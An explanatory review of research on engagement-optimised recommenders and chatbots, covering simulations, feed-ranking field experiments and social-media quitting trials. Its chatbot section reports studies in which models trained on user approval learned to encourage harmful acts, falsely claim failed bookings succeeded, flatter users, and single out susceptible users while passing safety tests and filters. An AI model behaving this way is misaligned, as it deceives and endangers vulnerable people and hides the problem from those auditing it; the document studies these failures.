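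Livella and colleagues paired two modules. One gained a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user rejected it. The other gained a point when the user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use. The researchers compared this system with one that had two engagement-seeking modules. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, varying β and how addictive people found the content.

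With the engagement-seeking system, users who found most content addictive usually became "addicted", meaning that they chose short-term rewards too often. Those who found little of it addictive gradually left, and few users of either kind settled into moderate use. Adding the restraining module made moderate use more common, but many users eventually quit. Updating both modules with every interaction worked best, substantially reducing addiction in all the populations and keeping moderate use stable. This method also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

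According to the published abstract, this did not sacrifice engagement, but the abstract gives no figures for engagement or addiction. The researchers had also labelled states in the simulation as healthy or harmful. A real service would have to work out from behaviour whether a two-hour session was harmful, and its owners would have to accept a module that is rewarded when people stay away.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

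A chatbot can learn manipulation without a long horizon because it can influence its ratings within a single conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four settings, using conversations of only one or two turns (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
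|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

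The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all these situations. In each round, it talked to many users played by other language models, which also gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made it more likely to give replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the worst-rated. Nobody showed the chatbot how to manipulate people. Some replies happened to be slightly more encouraging than others and earned better ratings, and the next round started with the model trained on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave this way.

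Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than a change of preferences, because the chatbot exploited weaknesses the users already had. For example, a user looking for permission to drink gave a good rating to a reply that granted it.

### Singling out susceptible users

Because most people might reject such replies, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. The "gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice.

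When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. Treating the groups differently earned the highest ratings. Other differences in the background information were enough for this targeting, even without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

This makes the problem hard to find. Among 1,000 users, 20 would be at risk, and an auditor who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of missing all of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users from the original model.

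### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings but learned a subtler form of deception, talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

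Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who relied on it could easily have been reassured.

### What later experiments changed

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. Harmful targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy conversations (a correlation of −0.84), because they found harmless ways to earn high ratings, but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings.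 Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as whether the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues used only the best- and worst-rated sixteenths of the conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could strongly influence training if its rating was high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, which mainly reinforces things a model already tends to say. This gives a model that starts out safe some protection.

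A more basic qualification concerns what information the chatbot can get about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot in conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to each user's emotional state at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault and readers give a verdict.

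The original model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. This share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the proportion of training users who wanted validation. The chatbot could still distinguish posters who had been found at fault from those who had not as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty made little difference. In runs where a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, the increase was 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for people who made no request.

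When users stated their goals during training, the chatbot singled out the susceptible ones, as in the earlier experiments. It told at least 96% of validation-seekers that they were not at fault, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with everyone else. So a chatbot may exploit susceptible people selectively if it can recognise them, and become less candid with everybody if it can't. Companion apps that store memories seem likely to make susceptible users easier to recognise, although the published training methods differ in how much of that information they use.

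*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on longer conversations did not solve the problem. A chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. It still learned many of the same tricks as a chatbot trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

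A promising alternative is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025) describes training in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In simulations and in experiments with people, this method served users better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on a believable forecast of the outcome, which is easier to produce for a purchase than for a year of companionship.

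### How realistic the simulated users are

All these results depend on users whose reactions the researchers designed. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that the simulation need not represent most people, because a chatbot can learn to target even a small minority who reward harmful replies. But those users must give feedback, and the chatbot must be able to recognise them.

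Some evidence suggests that real users' feedback can also reward harmful behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be undermining users' judgement, for example by validating beliefs about persecution or scripting personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but conversations with greater potential to undermine users' judgement received higher approval ratings. Training on those ratings without correction could reinforce the behaviour.

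Language models are imperfect stand-ins for people in conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered the chatbot and sought a relationship with it more than real users did. With real users, flattery by one side led to more from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how willing people are to be flattered and miss how a real user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's flattery over many turns.

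Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but those platforms offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people, so the cases can't show that the training was responsible.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

Some feeds, including those of YouTube and Kuaishou, already use long horizons. The incentive in the recommender simulations therefore exists in real products, though the simulations can't show how strongly it affects people.

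Most chatbot training uses a shorter time horizon. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that existing methods consider only people's immediate preferences and ignore how those preferences may deteriorate over time. *Position* (2026) adds that companies seldom measure long-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results are therefore evidence about short-term approval, not about a companion that makes users dependent over months.

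Researchers are developing methods that could let chatbots plan further ahead. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes a system that plans several turns ahead to maximise how much the user writes over a whole conversation. The paper presents this amount as a useful measure of engagement for companies, many of which charge by the amount of text.

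Companies can also select for long-term effects without training for them. A developer that keeps whichever version of a chatbot brings more people back is doing something similar to the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied. This selects for effects that appear during the test, which lasts a few hours at Chai and a week at Meta.

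## Field experiments that changed what a feed optimises

Simulated users react however their designers program them to. To learn how real people react, researchers and companies have changed the ranking of live feeds for randomly chosen users without changing the rest of the product.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The simplest alternative to an engagement ranking is chronological order, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to the summary in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people given the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

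Gauthier and colleagues also ran the X experiment that Graham described, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American participants to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on.

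Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

Neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing within seven weeks, even though the algorithmic ranking held people's attention better. An index of low wellbeing, based on life-satisfaction questions, rose by 0.03 SD when the algorithm was turned on and by 0.01 SD when it was turned off. The published figures imply that the first result is compatible with anything from a tiny improvement to a worsening of 0.1 SD. The second is more precise and makes a change of more than about 0.05 SD unlikely.

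People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues checked what these users' chronological feeds would contain, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had followed while using it, which may be why switching it off changed so little. If so, the Meta experiment could have missed effects that the algorithm had before the experiment began. The two groups on X may also have differed in other ways, since choosing the chronological feed takes some effort.

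This resembles the preference shift that Carroll and colleagues modelled, but someone who follows a new account may just have found one that suits a taste they already had.

### What people say they want to see

A question about life satisfaction may be too broad to detect the effect of a change in one app. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked people about individual posts instead. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the ten tweets at the top of each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

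| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed increased time spent on the service. People slightly preferred its tweets overall to those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. The ranked tweets also made readers feel a little happier (0.12 SD), as well as sadder and more anxious, and worsened their opinion of the other political side by 0.17 SD.

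Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed and made readers happier. However, it was less hostile mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents, and attacks on those opponents were about as common as before. Even on reflection, people can want to hear only their own side. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted largely avoided this problem.

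Nobody used this third feed in daily life, so its effect on usage is unknown. It also drew on only twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform could choose from thousands and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that an algorithm that learns from people's behaviour may show them things they don't want because of which behaviour it learns from. In the study that 24matins reported on, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then calculated how strongly each person's ranking of the values correlated with the values in different sets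 of posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation was −0.15 for the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with people's values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply to object, and X's formula has long given a reply far more weight than a like. An algorithm that learns from replies may therefore show people more posts like the ones they argue with.

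The study was an audit, not an experiment, and its data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues present the explanation as a theory that still needs a causal test. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

If the theory is right, it matters at least as much for companion chatbots, where replies are the most common signal. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot messages likely to get a reply, the chatbot became less friendly.

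### Moving hostile posts out of sight

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when hostile political posts become harder to find on X. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed, used a language model to score the political posts, and rearranged them before the user saw them. The scoring covered eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

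The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. They also answered short questions in the feed about their emotions as they read. With fewer hostile posts, anger was 5.1 points lower out of 100 and sadness 3.7 points lower. With more, anger was 5.1 points higher and sadness 4.4 points higher. Calm and excitement didn't change.

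A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the feelings were short-lived. The measures also differed. In the later survey, participants reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, which may not capture a small change in how a session feels.

The calmer feed seems likely to have slightly reduced engagement on X, though accounts differ. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, or in the share of posts that people liked or reposted. Covering the version published in *Science* in 2025, The Decoder reported that people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog, also covering that version, reported that they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw, which is a common measure of engagement.

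### Five other rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest independent test of alternative rankings. The researchers noted that an earlier field experiment had shown that toxic content attracts more engagement. To find out what would happen if feeds promoted constructive posts instead, they held a competition for ideas. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American adults. A browser extension applied the chosen methods to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, except for a control group of 2,729 whose feeds were unaltered.

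Each of the others had one of five rankings:

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- The second did the same and moved down insults, attacks and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
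- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. One component of that measure, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The second and fifth rankings had statistically significant effects on their own. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds.

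The rise on X is evidence against the idea that a company's ranking already captures as much attention as possible, so that any change for the user's sake must reduce it. Stray and colleagues conclude that this cannot be assumed for every platform. But the amounts are tiny, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it would have missed time that people shifted to or from their phones.

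The users who stayed longer on X did not necessarily enjoy it more. An index of people's experiences on social media worsened by 0.038 SD. The added news and the posts that defied stereotypes caused most of the decline, perhaps because the news was often bad and the posts challenged people's beliefs. Replacing political posts may also have removed some that people valued. Adding news was one of the two methods that clearly reduced hostility, so a feed can improve how people regard their opponents while becoming slightly less pleasant to use.

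The experiment found no effect on wellbeing, but this is limited evidence that engagement ranking doesn't harm it, because none of the five rankings selected posts expected to make users happier, less lonely or better rested. Four were designed to reduce political hostility and the fifth to inform people.

### The reminder that kept people up

For a week in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to help its users rest by promoting videos in which 28 celebrities, speaking as if to a friend, told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results for 200,000 users, half of whom the platform had randomly assigned to the campaign.

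The platform did not force anyone to watch. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the score of each reminder video:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the platform's normal prediction of how well a video suits the user at that moment, and b is the boost. Once a reminder appeared in someone's feed, the platform removed the boost for that person. About 18% of the campaign group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

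During the campaign week, people in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Most of them never saw a reminder, so the implied effect on those who saw one because of the campaign was about 93% more night-time use. Overall use remained about 1% higher for six weeks before returning to normal. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, when the study ended.

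Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. It seldom showed these users celebrity videos, so it got little data that could correct its estimate. The campaign showed them such a video, they watched it, and the recommender updated its predictions of what else they might like. In the following weeks, their feeds contained more videos about games and anime, which celebrity fans also tended to watch, and fewer about books and current affairs.

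Several checks support this account. People who never opened the app at night used it no more than before, and time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same. Types of video more closely associated with celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain a larger share of the feed. But the researchers inferred the learning from changes in the feeds rather than observing the model's updates. Viewers also played a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the reminders had made viewers keener to watch. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change.

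Whichever explanation is right, the reminder did not work as intended. A person could take it as advice, but the recommender handled it as another video that some people watched to the end. The feed may well have become better at matching videos to tastes. However, Luo and colleagues measured usage and viewing rather than sleep or mood, and someone can enjoy a better selection of videos at 3 a.m. and feel worse for it in the morning.

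A companion chatbot trained to get replies could have the same problem. If "you should get some sleep" tends to get an affectionate reply, training would reinforce the message whether or not the user went to bed. This is an inference from the video experiment, but it suggests that developers should judge such messages by whether users stop chatting.

### Short and long windows

These results have two possible explanations. One is that engagement and satisfaction conflict, so a company has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The other is that they conflict only in the short term, because people keep using an annoying feed for weeks or months before they leave. A test that ends too early would then record the extra use but miss the departures.

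An invented example shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose a service loses 1% of its users each month. A less sensational feed lowers use per person by 3% but reduces the monthly loss to 0.7%. A three-month test would find total use about 2% lower, and the company would probably reject the new feed. Total use would catch up after about ten months, and after two years it would be 4% higher.

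Companies have reported such reversals. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, they visited less at first and more later. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the workshop review with Cunningham and colleagues, about another case. In 2019 Facebook stripped some users' feeds of all the quality signals it had added over the years, such as predictions of whether a post was clickbait. According to Stray, these people used the platform less. Iyer, who had worked at Meta, said the benefit of such signals takes two years to appear, and that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for better ones later.

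Stray also said that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for years are probably getting something out of it. The workshop concluded that using survey answers can also improve retention. Milli and colleagues cite this conclusion as a reason to hope that companies could give stated preferences more weight without losing users.

Some of the conflict may come from mislabelled data rather than short tests. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what they call tolerance, in which someone starts on an item out of curiosity and realises they don't want it, but carries on for a while. For example, a viewer might speed through a video to see whether it gets better. The recommender records a click and some watch time, which most systems treat as signs of interest.

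In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described tolerance as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. In logs from shopping and short-video services, people who showed more tolerance became less active. Zou and colleagues then stopped counting tolerance as ordinary interest in live tests on a video platform with millions of users. The share of people who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%, which they call a substantial gain at that scale. The gain took a day to appear, so in this case a company could have served its users better without waiting two years to benefit.

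The second reading is therefore right about some things. People resent clickbait, excessive notifications and videos that waste their time, and they eventually use the product less, which a longer test can detect. But most of the evidence comes from companies, which have more reason to publicise changes that helped both their users and their figures than changes that helped only their users.

These tests also leave a gap in the argument, because they only compare engagement now with engagement later. If a feed serves a habit that people regret but do not break, a longer test of retention will make the feed look better. The sleep reminder illustrates the risk, since night-time use was still above normal during eight further weeks of measurement. Hostile political posts may be another example, as people said they didn't want them but apparently spent less time on X without them.

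How long a test needs to run depends on what it is meant to find. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. The tests at Meta and Chai were much shorter, so they can't show whether people will value a companion for years, tire of it, or struggle to give it up.

### Wellbeing over months and years

Only two of the experiments by outside researchers, the seven-week study of X's feeds and the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge, measured wellbeing more broadly than momentary emotions. Neither found an effect. These results count against the claim that engagement ranking, as opposed to social media as a whole, does large and rapid damage to the average adult user, but they don't rule out smaller or slower effects.

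The comparisons were also limited. A chronological feed doesn't try to predict engagement, but it may be worse than a ranked feed in some respects and better in others. Finding the two about equal is little evidence of how people would fare with a feed built for their benefit. People in all these experiments kept the rest of the product, including endless scrolling and, on video apps, autoplay. If those features cause most of the harm, changing the order of the posts would not reveal it.

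Changing the feeds of a few thousand people does not change what gets posted. Milli and colleagues point out that engagement ranking encourages people to write posts that will rank well, and these posts appear even in chronological feeds. Immorlica and colleagues modelled this effect. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, creators would adapt, and the effect on users could be larger than any of these experiments found.

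Averages can also conceal harm to a minority. Suppose a ranked feed lowered the wellbeing of one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the rest. The average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, too little for the study of X's feeds to have detected. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups of users. Their participants were adults who used X at least several times a month, so the study offers no evidence about teenagers.

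## Experiments in which people quit or limited social media

Other researchers have paid people to quit an app or use it less, and measured how they fared. These experiments estimate the effect of using the app, rather than the effect of how it ranks posts. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses birthday reminders, the neighbourhood group and news of friends, and fills the time with something else. If they feel better, any of these changes could be the reason.

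### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Yet participants had wanted to be paid an average of $180 to leave for a month, according to the American Economic Association, and some said they missed it.

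*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which Meta took part in before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away from the platform. Both groups knew they were in a study about quitting, which reduced the risk that one would report feeling better only because it expected to. Meta also ran its own deactivation study, which it did not publish.

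Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. An index combines the three answers, and the table compares the effects on this index with other differences in mood or mental health. The figures for psychological treatments and the trend among young adults come from studies that used different scales.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.04 SD |
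| Leaving Facebook | 0.06 SD |
| Fall in the control group's mood around the election | 0.07–0.09 SD |
| Gap between men and women | 0.22 SD |
| Average effect of psychological treatments | 0.27 SD |
| Decline among Americans aged 18–24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 SD |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats | 0.48 SD |

Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

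The Instagram result is also less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having tested 61 outcomes. Reason (2025) made this point in criticising a post on X that emphasised the improvement. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.11 SD), which fits public concern about that group, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

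Tracking data from some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but cut their total phone use by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram replaced all of their Instagram time with other apps. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with rivals such as TikTok and YouTube. If all engagement-driven feeds do similar harm, a trial in which people swapped one for another would detect little of it.

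Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. People who depend on Facebook for company or income may well have declined.

### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, and the largest came from a trial of only 140 people. The average, weighted towards the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the effect of leaving Facebook in the large trial.

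Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have reached conflicting conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), which was preregistered, covered experiments in which people stopped using social media completely. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, it found no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction, and breaks of nearly a month worked no better than shorter ones. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025), which also included people who only cut down, found an improvement of about 0.16 standard deviations. It concluded that breaks should last at least a week and tentatively suggested that about three weeks might be best.

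A similar dispute concerns an earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, which found no significant benefit. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* alleged that Ferguson had miscalculated effects, used wrong sample sizes and chosen studies badly, and that correcting these errors would make the benefit significant. After Babel is the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt, a leading proponent of the view that social media has damaged young people's mental health. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* divided Ferguson's own figures by duration. People who quit for a day did worse by 0.18 SD, those who quit for a week hardly changed, and those who quit for several weeks did better by 0.20 SD. This pattern is plausible, since people who quit for a day may feel the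 inconvenience without having time to find anything better to do. But the critics divided the data after they knew the results, and the abstinence review found no such pattern.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the trials. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) covered 32 articles with 5,544 participants, or about 170 per article. By a standard calculation, a simple trial with 170 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take nearly 9,000 people. Small trials therefore can't rule out or establish a benefit as small as the one from leaving Facebook. Establishing one is especially hard because people always know that they have quit and may expect to feel better. The review's participants had an average age of 23 and 70% were female, and none of its studies were of children.

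Correlations do not solve the problem. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 review of experiments, notes that observational studies consistently link social media use to poorer mental health. But when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual observational methods to their own participants, the results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones, sometimes in direction.

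### Separating habit from self-control

A small effect on mood doesn't show whether people use these apps more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) investigated this with about 2,000 American adults who installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

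The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app now makes a person want it more later, and self-control problems, where they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur alone, as when someone forms a habit of practising the piano and is glad of it.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a reduction of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, it would have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

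To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. Without being paid to use it, 89% of this group set limits tight enough to cut into their usual use, which people who expect to stick to their plans have no reason to do. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

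The researchers then used a model to work out how habit and self-control problems combine in the long run. In the model, people carry a stock of habit, s, from one three-week period to the next:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

Here x is current use, and ρ is the share of the habit that survives from one period to the next. The rate at which the effect of the payments faded implies that ρ is about 0.3, and that an extra minute a day in one period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. The additions in all later periods sum to about 0.49.

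The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which the researchers take as the direct effect of removing self-control problems. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use again, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by 153 gives the headline estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

Only about half of this effect appeared in the experiment, and the rest depends on the model. The model predicts that limits will increasingly reduce use as the habit fades, but their effect shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, perhaps because people lost motivation. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the limits eliminated self-control problems entirely, although many participants could override them. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave larger estimates.

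Participants also underestimated their use over the following three weeks, but only by about 4%. The two-self model's assumption that users foresee their own overuse is therefore roughly correct.

The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and emphasise that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

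None of this shows that optimising for engagement causes the overuse. Participants restricted web browsers more than any other app except Facebook, and a browser has no feed of its own, though it can open sites that do. The 2026 brief suggests that people will want to allow themselves more of a merely engaging feature in future, but will want to restrict an addictive one. A company could use this distinction to test autoplay, by adding it for a random half of its users and seeing whether they are more likely than the rest to set time limits.

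### The collective trap

People may also use an app because everyone else is on it, even if they wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might hold them to their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest. The table shows the average answers of students who used each app.

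| What happens | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participating students to do so | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. The median Instagram user would want about $10 in compensation if everyone left, so the evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok.

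The usual way to value a free product is to ask what people would need to give it up. For TikTok, that gives an average benefit of $55. But the figure compares using TikTok with being absent while everyone else is there:

amount needed to leave = value of using it − value of being the only one absent

Suppose that a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, and that using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 on average. The standard measure compares using TikTok with being the only one absent and shows a gain of $55, so being the only one absent must be worth −$79. The student keeps using TikTok to avoid that larger loss, but is still $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it.

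A company can therefore make people value its product more by making life worse for those who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't have one.

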